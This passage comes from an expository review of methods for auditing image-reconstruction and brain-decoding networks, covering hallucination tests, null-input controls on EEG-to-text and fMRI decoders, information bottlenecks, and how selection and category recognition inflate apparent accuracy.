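Here f₁ and f₂ are the Fourier coefficients of the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over one ring. Agreement normally falls as the detail becomes finer. If it drops below a set level at too coarse a frequency, the test flags the patch. Kc and colleagues set that frequency limit using either patches where they had identified hallucinations with a medical officer's advice or the maps of Bhadra and colleagues.

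On four MRI scans of children, divided into 196 patches, the results were:

| Method | Share of frequencies recorded | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | nearly all | 1.0% |
| Pseudoinverse | half | 11.2% |
| Pseudoinverse | a third | 30.6% |
| U-Net | a third | 21.9% |
| Total variation | a third | 21.4% |

The learned prior made up for some of the loss from skipping two thirds of the frequencies, but the U-Net still did worse than the plain pseudoinverse with half of the frequencies. The table also shows that this test and the null-space map measure different things. The pseudoinverse has the most flagged patches, even though it produces no hallucinations by Bhadra and colleagues' definition. This test counts missing and blurred detail as well as invented detail, so its rate doesn't measure false structures alone.

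Kc and colleagues trained a network on CT scans from six patients to enlarge low-resolution images fourfold, then evaluated it on 188 images from another patient. The test flagged 3.7% of 12,032 patches in a smooth version of these images, which resembled the training data, and 6.5% in a sharper version. A more advanced network had a PSNR 2 to 3 dB higher, but the test flagged slightly more of its patches, 4.2% and 7.5%. Kc and colleagues say some of the increase could be false alarms. They also tuned the test on five images from the test patient, so the rates may not carry over to other patients.

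The rates depend heavily on the settings. For CT scans reconstructed from only 36 viewing angles, one setting flagged nothing, while a stricter frequency limit with smaller patches flagged several regions. A medical officer confirmed errors there, including bowel anomalies and spurious dark bands. The method also missed some errors in the MRI scans, and the null-space map missed one of them too.

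Even so, it did better than the Hallucination Index, which scores the whole image by comparing the statistical distributions of reconstructed and reference images. The index rated the U-Net given a third of the frequencies better than the pseudoinverse given nearly all of them.

*CHEM* (2025) looks for hallucinations in a wavelet or shearlet representation of the image, which describes it as a sum of small localised patterns. This may find coherent false structures better than methods that score each pixel separately. One such method, which *CHEM* uses for comparison, trains a second network to predict the size of the error at each pixel. After training, that network needs only the reconstruction, so it can run on new patients. But it learned from errors in cases with known answers, so its predictions for an unusual patient also depend on a prior.

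### A good prior is often right about the free component

A good prior may fill in the free component correctly, so the presence of a free component alone is no reason for distrust. In another experiment, Iagaru and colleagues reduced handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12. This turns 784 numbers into 144, so the null space has at least 640 dimensions. A network trained without noise still restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, with no hallucinations. It even succeeded with the digits 1, 3 and 4, which the training set did not contain.

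No two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same small image. The small image alone leaves most of the numbers in the output undetermined, but knowing that it shows a digit is enough to determine the rest. This depended on clean data. When Iagaru and colleagues added noise about as large as the differences between the most similar small images, networks trained on the noisy data began to hallucinate, and more noise led to more hallucinations.

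The split therefore shows which parts of the output can be trusted only as far as the prior can, not which parts are wrong. An auditor can check the measured component against the patient's own data, but checking the free component requires other evidence, such as complete scans of similar patients. Checking detail finer than a telescope can resolve likewise requires evidence from outside the observation.

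A saliency map cannot show which parts of the output the input could have determined, because the free component may also depend strongly on the input. Suppose an instrument measures only the sum of two pixels, and in every training image the left pixel was three times as bright as the right one. A network that has learned this rule turns a reading of 4 into (3, 1) and a reading of 8 into (6, 2). The difference between its two output pixels is always half the reading, so integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 attribute the entire difference to the reading. But the rule that turns a sum into a difference came from training. If a new object has the values (1, 3), the reading is again 4, and the network returns (3, 1) with the same saliency map.

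## How much of the input does the output need?

Nobody can write down the measurement process for a brain decoder, so an auditor can't calculate which parts of the output the data could have determined. The auditor can instead remove information from the input and measure how much of the performance remains. A null-input control removes all information about the target, and a bottleneck test limits how much information gets through.

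### What should a null input preserve?

A null input should break the link between the input and its target but otherwise match real data in format, range of values and statistical patterns. This match matters because an unfamiliar input, such as the black squares that Hu and colleagues avoided, can disrupt a network by itself. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give the model a real recording that belongs to a different target.

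The one-number example shows how much this choice matters. True values average 100 with a variance of 100, the poor instrument's noise variance is 900, and the best weight for its reading is k = 0.1. These are the mean squared errors of three models with different inputs:

| Model | Correct reading | Another object's reading | Random numbers near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 90 | 110 | 200 |
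| k = 0.9 | 730 | 910 | 8,201 |
| Trained on shuffled readings (k = 0) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The best model's error rises by 20 when it receives another object's reading. The error rises by 110 when the model receives random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, a common kind of noise in this research, mostly because real readings are hardly ever near 0. An auditor who used the random numbers would overestimate the model's dependence on its input more than fivefold.

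The last row describes a new model trained on shuffled readings. Because shuffled readings contain no information about the target, the best the model can learn is to answer 100 every time. Comparing its error of 100 with the best model's 90 shows how much real readings improve on the prior alone. Comparing 110 with 90 shows how much the existing model's output depends on the reading.

These comparisons can lead to different conclusions. The error of the model with k = 0.9 rises by 180 when the reading is wrong, so the model depends heavily on its input, even though it would do better without a reading. An auditor who only fed noise to the trained model would miss that it uses the reading badly.

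Replacing the input with noise can also leave some of its information intact. If a recording contains one block of numbers per word, noise with the same number of blocks still reveals the sentence's length. Such noise is suitable for testing whether brain activity adds information beyond the length, but not for testing how much the whole input contributes.

### EEG-to-text models and teacher forcing

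Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Several groups have trained networks to reconstruct, from a person's EEG, the sentence that person was reading. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such networks use the EEG at all.

Jo and colleagues used ZuCo, a public collection of EEG and eye-tracking recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. The eye tracking shows which word the person was reading, and 840 numbers describe the EEG for each word. In Wang and Ji's 2022 model, an encoder converts these numbers into input for BART, a language model pretrained on text, which then generates the sentence. Jo and colleagues also tried two other language models, PEGASUS and T5, and made sure that no sentence appeared in both the training and test data.

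They trained each model once on EEG and once on random numbers, then tested both versions on both kinds of input. The table gives BLEU-1 scores, roughly the percentage of generated words that also occur in the true sentence. "Forced" means the evaluation used teacher forcing.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART | PEGASUS | T5 | BART, forced | PEGASUS, forced | T5, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
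| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 8.5 | 16.6 | 39.3 | 38.2 | 43.5 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 8.6 | 15.4 | 39.3 | 38.3 | 43.5 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 9.1 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 39.1 | 43.5 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 9.1 | 15.5 | 39.7 | 39.2 | 43.6 |

A language model generates one word at a time from the words before it. With teacher forcing, the software replaces the model's own previous words with the correct ones. To predict the last word of "The film is dull", the model is given "The film is", from which a good model can often guess a suitable word without any brain data. Teacher forcing is normal in training, but it is unsuitable for testing a communication device, because in real use nobody knows in advance what the user wants to say.

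Earlier studies had used teacher forcing in their evaluations. Teacher forcing raised the scores from 8–17 to 38–44, whatever the input. For one film review, BART produced the same garbled sentence from EEG as from noise. Without teacher forcing, the EEG version turned this review into a sentence about someone elected to the US House of Representatives in 1946.

T5 may be a slight exception. The version trained on EEG lost 1.2 points when it received noise, and 1.1 points on a second selection of the data. But the T5 versions trained on noise, which can't have learned anything from EEG, also changed by 0.4 points when the test input changed. On the second selection, T5 trained and tested on noise scored 16.3, compared with 16.8 for EEG, so if T5 used the EEG, it gained very little from it.

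The result applies only to these models and this training, so it does not show that EEG lacks information about language. Training with teacher forcing may partly explain the result, because the correct previous words already reduce much of the error and leave little error for training the encoder.

*Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), a review, recommends that researchers compare their models with noise baselines, report scores with and without teacher forcing, and test EEG-trained models on noise. In *EEG-to-Text Translation*, Murad, Dahal and Rahimi (2025) repeat the warning that similar scores on noise would point to memorised text, but they report no noise baseline for their own model. Without teacher forcing, its BLEU-1 score on three of the ZuCo reading tasks was 12.2. In another study, BART trained and tested on noise had scored 14.2 on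 the same tasks, although the two studies may differ in other details. Murad, Dahal and Rahimi's model also turned two unrelated film reviews into the same sentence about a man born in New York City and raised in the Bronx.

### Do newer EEG systems pass the control?

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison on ZuCo with eight models and found no statistically significant difference between EEG and noise. They attribute this to the data, because EEG from the same person drifts from day to day and ZuCo contains no repeated readings that would let a model separate the effect of the sentence from the drift.

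They therefore built a new benchmark, COFETT. Over eight days, two people read Chinese sentences and then silently recalled them, with each sentence repeated four or sixteen times. The models produced an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning, rather than text. The score was its correlation with the embedding of the true sentence. The eight models scored between 9% and 17% with EEG, and between 1% and 7% with noise. Without the repetitions, the advantage of EEG over noise almost disappeared. The BART-based model, for example, scored 6.03% with EEG and 5.96% with noise.

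This is some evidence that EEG contains usable information about sentences, but the training and test data shared the same sentences, though they came from different sessions, so a model could succeed by recognising a sentence it already knew. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, that picking a sentence from a list of candidates, recovering its meaning and transcribing its exact words require different tests. COFETT's score measures closeness in meaning, so a good score would not show that a system can write out a new sentence. Each of the eight models also has the same published noise score, to two decimal places, on ZuCo and COFETT, even though ZuCo contains English sentences and COFETT contains Chinese ones. Separate runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so the noise baseline may not come from COFETT at all.

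Zhang, Bao and colleagues also measured how similar pairs of recordings were. For recordings by one person on different days, the similarity was 18.3% if the sentence was the same and 17.7% if it was different. For recordings made close together in time, the figures were 21.7% and 21.5%. The time of recording therefore affected similarity much more than the sentence did. A null recording should come from the same person and session as the original, or the control will also measure drift.

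Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, claim that their system, SemKey, passes the noise control. SemKey first predicts four properties of the sentence from the EEG: its topic, whether its sentiment is neutral, its length and how predictable its words are. It puts these predictions into a prompt for a language model, which also receives the encoded EEG at every step. The paper compares SemKey with Wang and Ji's older model and with GLIM, a 2025 system, running all three without teacher forcing. In the identification test, software tries to pick the true sentence out of 24 candidates by comparing each with the generated text, so chance is 4.2%.

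| System | Content words recovered from EEG | Content words recovered from noise | Correct identification with EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2.04% | 2.04% | 4.2% |
| GLIM | 1.24% | 0.56% | 10.7% |
| SemKey | 2.71% | 0.04% | 16.2% |

The older model produced the same sentence for every input. Yet it had the highest BLEU-1 score of the three models, 11.9%, when Wang and colleagues scored the outputs against only the original sentences. With teacher forcing, it also identified the correct sentence 68.5% of the time.

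SemKey generated gibberish when given noise, which Wang and colleagues take as proof that it depends strictly on the brain signal. But the noise was Gaussian, and the encoder was trained only on EEG. SemKey's output may have broken down for the same reason that the model's output did in the one-number example when the input was random numbers near 0. EEG from another sentence would have been a fairer test.

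The identification score is better evidence, because it requires the output to fit one sentence better than others. But a system that sorted sentences perfectly into four kinds and guessed within each kind would score about 17%. Some of that sorting may not need brain activity, because SemKey's encoder also receives labels for the participant and the dataset. In ZuCo, only version 1.0 contains film reviews, so a label for version 2.0 reveals that the text comes from Wikipedia.

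SemKey predicted the topic with 83.5% accuracy, which Wang and colleagues compare with a chance level of 50%. But Jo and colleagues counted about 4,500 film-review samples in ZuCo, and SemKey's data contain over 22,000 samples. If the test data have similar proportions, always answering "Wikipedia" would be right about 80% of the time. SemKey probably uses its input more than the older model does, but the noise test cannot show whether it uses the brain's response to the particular sentence.

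### Lambda, a measure of neural dependence

Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of methods for reconstructing pictures that people imagine, propose expressing the result of a null-input control as a number. They call it neural dependence, Λ:

Λ = average score with the real input − average score with the null input

They also define a normalised version:

Λ̃ = Λ / (average score with the real input − chance score)

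To estimate Λ, the auditor runs the trained pipeline on each recording and again on a recording from another trial, then scores both outputs against the first trial's target. Both runs have to use the same random seeds so that luck in the image generation doesn't affect the comparison. Selecting the best of many outputs would also distort the result, since Shirakawa and colleagues obtained convincing pictures from shuffled brain data this way. For imagined pictures, the target is the picture the person was asked to recall, because nobody can observe the imagined one. Training a new model on shuffled labels would measure something different, and Zhang, Liang and Zhou recommend reporting it separately.

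The choice of the other trial determines what Λ measures. Suppose a pipeline identifies the correct picture 80% of the time when chance is 50%. If substituting a recording from any other picture lowers the score to 50%, Λ is 30 points and Λ̃ is 1. If substituting a recording from another picture in the same category, such as another dog for a dog, lowers the score only to 75%, Λ is 5 points and Λ̃ is 0.17, so most of the above-chance performance comes from the category rather than the particular picture.

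Existing experiments contain estimates of the first kind. In two studies that Zhang, Liang and Zhou compare, human raters chose between two reconstructions from the same pipeline, one made from the correct brain recording and one from a different recording. Because the same generator produced both pictures, its realism favors neither. With Brain-Diffuser, raters chose the correct reconstruction 80.1% of the time for seen pictures and 74.0% for imagined ones, compared with 83.1% and 57.0% with MindEye2. With a system by Takagi and Nishimoto, neither rate differed significantly from chance.

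Zhang, Liang and Zhou describe Λ as a diagnostic that nobody has yet validated on independent data. They do not know how sensitive it is, or how much it reacts to leaked cues or to whether participants' eyes were open. A positive value within a category is needed to show that a picture's details came from the brain, but it doesn't show that any particular detail did. Like any test that replaces the whole input, Λ can't distinguish genuine information from a spurious cue.

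The normalised version, Λ̃, is described as the fraction of the above-chance score that comes from the trial's own signal, but it can exceed 1. In the one-number example, a constant answer has an error of 100. The best model reduces this to 90, but a wrong reading raises it to 110. If the constant answer is taken as chance, Λ̃ is 20/10 = 2, because the model relies on the wrong reading and does worse than it would with no reading. For the model with k = 0.9, Λ is 180, but Λ̃ is negative because the model's real performance is below chance. An auditor needs the raw scores to interpret such values.

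### BrainBits: limiting what gets through

A null-input control shows whether the output depends on the input. To find out how much input a given level of performance requires, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, force the brain data through a narrow passage:

1. A linear map compresses each recording x into a list of L numbers.
2. A further map predicts the latent features of the picture or text from these L numbers.
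3. The system's usual generator produces the output from the predicted features.
4. Training adjusts both maps so that the predicted features are as accurate as possible.
5. Repeating this for different values of L gives a curve of performance against the size of the bottleneck.

They add two reference points, a noise baseline and a ceiling. For the baseline, they train and run the bottlenecked system on random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Training on the noise lets the system adapt to its scale, and the result reflects what the prior achieves alone. For the ceiling, they skip the brain data and give the generator the true picture's latent features, since even a perfect translator could not be expected to do better than that.

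Mayo and colleagues applied the method to three systems that use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Two of them, Brain-Diffuser and a system by Takagi and Nishimoto, reconstruct photographs that participants looked at. The third, by Tang and others, reconstructs language.

Brain-Diffuser receives about 14,000 voxels from the visual areas. The table shows how much of its performance remained with a 50-dimensional bottleneck. DreamSim is a learned measure of how similar two pictures look to people, and SSIM is the structural similarity index.

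| Measure | Noise baseline | Ceiling | Performance kept with 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

The baselines affect how impressive these percentages are. On CLIP similarity, noise alone achieves at least 55% (0.48/0.88) of the full system's score, assuming the full system does not exceed its ceiling of 0.88. If the percentages compare raw scores, the share of the improvement over noise that remains is smaller, at most 89% for CLIP similarity and 69% for DreamSim.

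Mayo and colleagues also checked how much of the bottleneck the system used by counting the principal components, the independent directions of greatest variation, needed to explain 95% of the variance. This count, the effective dimension, was about 16 for a 50-dimensional bottleneck, compared with 2,257 for the fMRI data. They then tried to predict properties of the picture from the bottleneck's values. Brightness, contrast and edge strength could be predicted from small bottlenecks, and the predictions soon stopped improving as the bottleneck grew. Identifying the largest object, from 61 classes, required larger bottlenecks.

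The compression put most of its weight on voxels in the early visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that first processes signals from the eyes, and especially on its periphery. Larger bottlenecks put more weight on the same areas and hardly any on new ones.

The language results were weaker. That system receives about 90,000 numbers from the whole brain. With a bottleneck of 1,000 dimensions, it kept 50% of its performance on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words. It kept 26% on BLEU and 20% on METEOR, which both measure word overlap. These percentages must be shares of the improvement over noise, because the noise baseline for BERTScore was about 0.79 and half of any possible score would be lower. The effective dimension was only 5 to 20.

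A reader could not tell from the output how little information came through. One participant heard someone describe two people who had moved to a new neighbourhood in Florida and had both gone to college. With a bottleneck of one dimension, the system produced a fluent story about someone crying in a bathroom. With 100 dimensions, and with the full data, it produced equally fluent text about college and moving, though most of the details were wrong.

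### Does a small bottleneck mean little use of the brain?

Mayo and colleagues conclude that current systems use relatively little of the neural recordings and that many details come from the generator's prior. The claim about the prior is well supported. Both maps in their version of Brain-Diffuser are linear, so with 50 dimensions the predicted features can vary in at most 50 independent directions, and the generator has to supply everything else in the picture. It is harder to establish that the systems use little of the recordings.

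A single number can summarise many measurements. Suppose that 14,000 voxels all measure the target of the one-number example, each with independent noise of variance 900. The best estimate of the target has an error variance of 90 when it uses one voxel and about 0.06 when it uses the average of all of them. A one-dimensional bottleneck can pass on this average without losing any information about the target. The output then needs only one dimension but benefits from all 14,000 voxels. In Brain-Diffuser, a compression to 50 dimensions has about 700,000 weights, which are trained on complete recordings. The size of the bottleneck shows how many separate features the output needs, but measuring those features could take many more voxels.

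This also casts doubt on the ideal Mayo and colleagues set for such systems, which is to reach nearly full performance only when the bottleneck is large. That aim is reasonable for neuroscientists who want a system to use more of the brain's processing, but compressing the input efficiently doesn't make a system less trustworthy to an auditor.

The weight map gives more direct evidence about which voxels matter, but a voxel with a large weight may be a suppressor, which cancels noise in other voxels, and one with a small weight may duplicate its neighbours. To test whether the other visual areas matter, an auditor could train the system without the early visual cortex. If performance did not drop, the information would also be available in those other areas. Replacing one area's activity with its activity from another trial would test whether the existing system depends on that area.

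Dimensions are also not bits, despite the method's name. For a Gaussian signal with Gaussian noise, information theory gives the number of bits per measurement as

½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

The precise instrument in the one-number example, with a noise variance of 11.1, gives about 1.7 bits per reading, and the poor instrument gives about 0.08. Fifty independent dimensions as precise as the better instrument would carry 83 bits, enough to distinguish about 10²⁵ equally likely pictures, while fifty as noisy as the poor one would carry 3.8 bits, enough for about 14. Computers store each dimension as a 32-bit number, so 50 dimensions can't carry more than 1,600 bits, but fMRI noise probably keeps the real amount far below that. Mayo and colleagues plan to try a bottleneck that allows only a fixed set of values, which would give a firmer limit in bits.

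The comparison between effective dimensions of 16 and 2,257 has a related flaw. Principal components capture all variation, including noise, and fMRI noise can spread over many directions. Many of the 2,257 dimensions may therefore contain nothing a better system could use. The figure of 16 may be too low, because a direction with little variance can still matter if the next map amplifies it.

The curve also depends on the measure. On SSIM, the noise baseline and the ceiling are only 0.15 points apart, and 50 dimensions reached the full system's score. Further information from the brain would not raise this score unless it made the picture more similar in the particular way SSIM measures. On DreamSim, a quarter of the performance was still missing at 50 dimensions, which agrees with the finding that information about objects kept growing in larger bottlenecks. For language, the scores are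 so close to the noise baseline that there is little performance to lose. Mayo and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a system seem to need a larger bottleneck than it does.

Each point on the curve comes from a newly trained system, so the curve shows how much input a given level of performance requires, not how much the original system uses. Even if 50 dimensions are enough for a new version, the original may still use hundreds, some of which could have no effect on the score or even make the output worse. A null-input control on the original shows how much it depends on its input.

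An auditor could combine the methods by running each bottlenecked system on recordings of other pictures from the same category. If the scores for correct and incorrect recordings rose together as the bottleneck grew, the added dimensions would be improving the match to the category. If the gap between the scores widened, the added dimensions would be carrying information specific to the picture or a cue that happened to correlate with it.

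## Is the model reconstructing, or recognising a familiar kind of case?

A model can use information from its input and still extract only a category from it. A brain decoder might detect from a recording that someone is looking at a giraffe, then draw a typical giraffe instead of the one on the screen. It would still pass a null-input control, because swapping in a recording from another trial would usually change what it draws. Choosing one of 40 equally likely categories takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, while specifying an arbitrary black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels takes 100 bits.

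The most common score in this field hardly penalises such a model. In pairwise identification, software compares the output with the true picture and with one other test picture, and counts how often the true one is closer. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories. A model that recognises only categories is right half the time when both pictures belong to the same category, and with some probability q when they don't. For a large test set,

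accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

Shirakawa and colleagues, who derived this formula, point out that it gives 75% for two categories and a q of 1. With 40 categories and the same q, it gives 98.8%, even though the model can't tell one giraffe from another.

### Brain decoders and unfamiliar pictures

Shirakawa and colleagues tested Brain-Diffuser and Takagi and Nishimoto's system, which was possible because both teams had published their code. Both systems are text-guided, meaning their latent features include CLIP features of a text description as well as visual features. For comparison, Shirakawa and colleagues ran iCNN, an older method that adjusts an image until its features in the recognition network VGG19 match those predicted from brain activity. Some of the group had helped develop iCNN, so the comparison isn't independent.

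They first used the Natural Scenes Dataset, on which both newer systems had originally been evaluated. It contains 30,000 fMRI recordings per participant. All three methods captured the main content of the test photographs, and Brain-Diffuser also captured most of the layout.

The second dataset, Deeprecon, has test photographs from categories absent from the training data, as well as artificial images such as simple geometric shapes. On this dataset, the text-guided systems still produced realistic pictures, but much less accurate ones. Even when the participant had looked at a plain shape, the output was a realistic picture that differed greatly from it. The iCNN reconstructions remained faithful. However, Deeprecon has only about 8,000 recordings per participant, so a shortage of data could explain part of the text-guided systems' failure.

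In a further experiment on the Natural Scenes Dataset that kept the amount of data fixed, Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the text features of the photographs with UMAP, a method that arranges complex data on a flat map so that similar items stay close together. The map showed about 40 clusters, each described by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". Forty is a rough figure, because they chose the number by eye and UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups. A separate search with the DreamSim similarity measure also found training photographs that closely resembled the test photographs in subject and layout.

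They then removed one cluster at a time from the training data, such as all the skiing pictures, and tested the translator on that cluster. They also trained a control version on the same number of samples, drawn from all the clusters. Each set of predicted features was assigned to the cluster with the most similar average. Removing a cluster from training sharply lowered accuracy on that cluster, often to 0%, and the predictions moved towards clusters that the translator had seen. This is the best evidence that the translator works largely as a classifier, because the control rules out a shortage of data as the cause.

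Pairwise identification often stayed above chance for the removed clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues rightly take this as a warning about the score, but it also means that the predictions contained some information about unfamiliar pictures. A translator trained without pictures of skiing might still predict features of an outdoor scene.

The hardest test compared the predicted features with those of the true picture and all 8,859 training pictures. The true picture was identified almost 0% of the time with CLIP features, and moderately often with features from the middle layers of VGG19. This shows that the CLIP translator doesn't identify individual pictures, but its predictions may still carry more information than the category. A translator that always ranked the true picture 20th would also score 0%, although narrowing 8,860 candidates down to 20 takes 8.8 bits, more than the 5.3 needed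 to choose a category. The average rank of the true picture would have been more informative.

The last test, a recovery check, uses no brain data. It gives the generator the true picture's latent features, as Mayo and colleagues did to find the best result a perfect translator could achieve. The text-guided systems returned pictures with the right kind of content that clearly differed from the originals, whereas the iCNN results closely resembled them. In Brain-Diffuser, the visual features used for the first rough image were enough to recover the original well, but the CLIP features were not. Better brain recordings could not prevent this loss, because it occurs after translation.

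### Output dimension collapse

A short derivation shows how a translator can be confined to what it saw in training. Many brain decoders use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Let each row of X be a training recording and the same row of Y the latent features of the picture shown. With a penalty λ, the weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

For a new recording x, the predicted features are

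Wᵀx = Yᵀm = Σᵢ mᵢyᵢ, with m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x

Here yᵢ is the feature list of training picture i. Every prediction is a weighted sum of these lists, and the new recording affects only the weights mᵢ. Suppose each list has two numbers, and every training picture's list is a multiple of (2, 1). Then every prediction is also a multiple of (2, 1). If a new picture has the features (1, 2), the closest possible prediction is (1.6, 0.8), however good the recording is. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse.

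The derivation alone is less restrictive than it seems. The weights can be negative, so a weighted sum can lie far from any training picture, and if the training pictures vary in every direction, the derivation rules out no prediction. Even photographs that fall into 40 clusters vary in far more than 40 directions, because those within a cluster also differ from one another, just as no two giraffes have exactly the same features.

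Noise probably accounts for much of the rest. As in the one-number example, the weight k on the data depends on how the feature's variance compares with the noise variance. If the noise variance is 100, a feature that varies between clusters with a variance of 100 gets a k of 0.5. A feature that varies only within clusters, with a variance of 1, gets a k of about 0.01. The regression therefore keeps much of the difference between a giraffe and an airplane and removes nearly all of the difference between two giraffes.

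More varied training data can prevent the collapse. Shirakawa and colleagues simulated clustered features and noisy brain data, and always trained the regression on 500,000 samples. The regression never identified a new cluster when the training data had few clusters, but with enough of them it identified new clusters as accurately as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so the training set has to vary in every relevant direction but doesn't have to contain something close to every possible picture.

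An early brain decoder shows that this can work in practice. Miyawaki and colleagues (2008) trained it on 400 random black-and-white patterns of 10 by 10 squares. Separate decoders predicted the contrast at different places in the image, and their combined predictions reconstructed letters and geometric shapes that had not appeared in training. Retrieval could only have returned one of the 400 training patterns, while combining local predictions can in principle produce any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns.

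The derivation also assumes that all features share the same voxels as inputs, so choosing different voxels for different features can reduce the problem. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) reports that a recent study by Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani used this kind of sparsity to reconstruct unfamiliar images from small datasets. That result comes from the same group as the criticism. The derivation covers only linear translators, but Shirakawa and colleagues suspect that nonlinear ones are even more prone to collapse.

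Across the five decoders that Zhang, Liang and Zhou compared, human raters' accuracy was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones. Imagined pictures also produce a weaker signal, so these results don't show how a decoder would handle an unfamiliar category.

### Keeping the best of several outputs

The same brain recording can produce many different pictures, depending on the diffusion model's starting noise. Takagi and Nishimoto generated five for each test photograph and presented the one that recognition networks rated most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test set, which removed any information about the photographs, then ran the trained system and again kept the best of five pictures. Some of these pictures matched the photographs convincingly.

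The probability of a lucky match rises quickly with the number of attempts. If a random picture passes as a match with probability p, at least one of n independent pictures passes with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a p of 20% and five pictures, this is 67%. Picking the best match also adds information about the answer, because the person or program picking has to know the true photograph. Choosing one of five pictures can add as much as log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, almost half of what it takes to choose among 40 categories.

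Selecting examples is more effective when the outputs vary little. If a system draws only 40 kinds of picture, all equally often, five random attempts include the right kind about 12% of the time, so a few hundred test photographs would yield enough striking examples to fill a page. The shuffled-data demonstration also consists of selected examples, so it shows that the procedure can produce convincing pictures from shuffled data, but not how often it does.

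This criticism doesn't apply to Brain-Diffuser, whose developers did not select pictures in this way. For a later report on reconstruction, which Shirakawa and colleagues consider fairer, researchers generated five pictures and chose three at random. Shirakawa and colleagues also accept that the text-guided systems can usefully illustrate the meaning a decoder has extracted. They object only to calling the result a reconstruction of what the person saw.

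### How much evidence is a convincing picture?

Kamitani and Shirakawa turn these objections into a calculation. They call a reconstruction genuine if its content reflects this particular target, and spurious if it comes only from a prior or a category. How much a passed test should change our minds depends on how often each kind passes:

odds after the test = odds before × P(pass if genuine) / P(pass if spurious)

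The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the odds that a reconstruction is genuine are 1 to 9 before the test. If the test is whether the picture looks realistic, nearly every reconstruction from a diffusion model will pass. With pass rates of 95% for genuine and 90% for spurious reconstructions, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and passing improves the odds only to 1 to 8.5. If both kinds always passed, the odds would not change.

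Now suppose the test is to pick the true picture out of 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction passes 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 90, and a pass raises the odds that the reconstruction is genuine to 10 to 1.

These pass rates are illustrative, and the 1% depends heavily on the other candidates. If the other 99 pictures came at random from 40 equally common categories, usually only two or three would share the true picture's category. A model that recognised the category perfectly and then guessed among the pictures in it would be right about 37% of the time. The likelihood ratio would fall from 90 to 2.4, and the odds would rise only to about 1 to 4. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend taking the other candidates from the same category as the true picture.

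They call the gap between how surprising a match seems and how surprising it is *phantom evidence*. In their example, an observer imagines that the system could have produced any of a million pictures, so a lucky match seems to have a one-in-a-million chance. If the system really produces only 50 distinguishable kinds of picture, the chance is one in 50, and the observer has overestimated the evidence by a factor of 20,000. Keeping the best of 20 attempts raises the chance of a lucky match from 2% to 33%. Higher resolution makes the problem worse because it increases the number of pictures the observer imagines without necessarily increasing the number the system can distinguish.

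Sharpening a picture after the recording can't add information about the target either. This follows from the data-processing inequality, provided that the sharpening uses no other information about the target. A prior about giraffes can improve the average reconstruction, but it can't show how this giraffe differs from others.

A large gallery of good examples also provides less evidence than it seems to. If n results have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they count as only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. For example, a hundred results with a pairwise correlation of 0.1 count as about nine independent ones.

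Even a hard identification test can mislead if it uses the same features as the model. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a reanalysis of Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima's 2024 method for reconstructing imagined pictures. Pictures made from decoded CLIP features alone looked quite different from their targets. Pairwise identification using CLIP features was still about 75% accurate, because the method had adjusted the pictures to have those features. Identification using pixel values was almost at chance. Kamitani and Shirakawa disclose that they both took part in the reanalysis, which is still a preprint.

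The argument applies Bayes' rule correctly, but an auditor has to decide what counts as spurious before using it, because random outputs, category guesses and copies of training pictures pass a given test at different rates. Reconstructions are also often only partly genuine, for instance with the right layout but invented details. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the likelihood ratio depends on the chosen alternative. They recommend measuring the spurious pass rate with a null-input control that runs the complete procedure, including any selection of outputs.

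### Comparing a network with retrieval

Computer vision researchers met the same problem earlier, when they trained networks to reconstruct an object's full 3D shape from a single photograph. Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, compared three leading networks with two simple methods that can only recognise:

- The clustering method sorted the training shapes into 500 groups. It assigned each new image to a group and returned that group's average shape.
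- The retrieval method learned to match images with shapes, and returned the training shape that seemed to fit best.

The comparison used all 55 classes of ShapeNet, a collection of computer models of objects such as chairs and airplanes, with 70% of the shapes for training and 20% for testing. The score was intersection over union, the volume two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together. Retrieval had the highest mean and median score of the five methods and did best in 30 of the 55 classes. Clustering beat two of the three networks, AtlasNet and OGN, but not Matryoshka Networks.

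An oracle that selected the training shape most similar to the true test shape did much better than every other method. The random split had therefore put shapes very similar to the test shapes into the training set. A network could do well on this test without inferring any geometry from the photograph.
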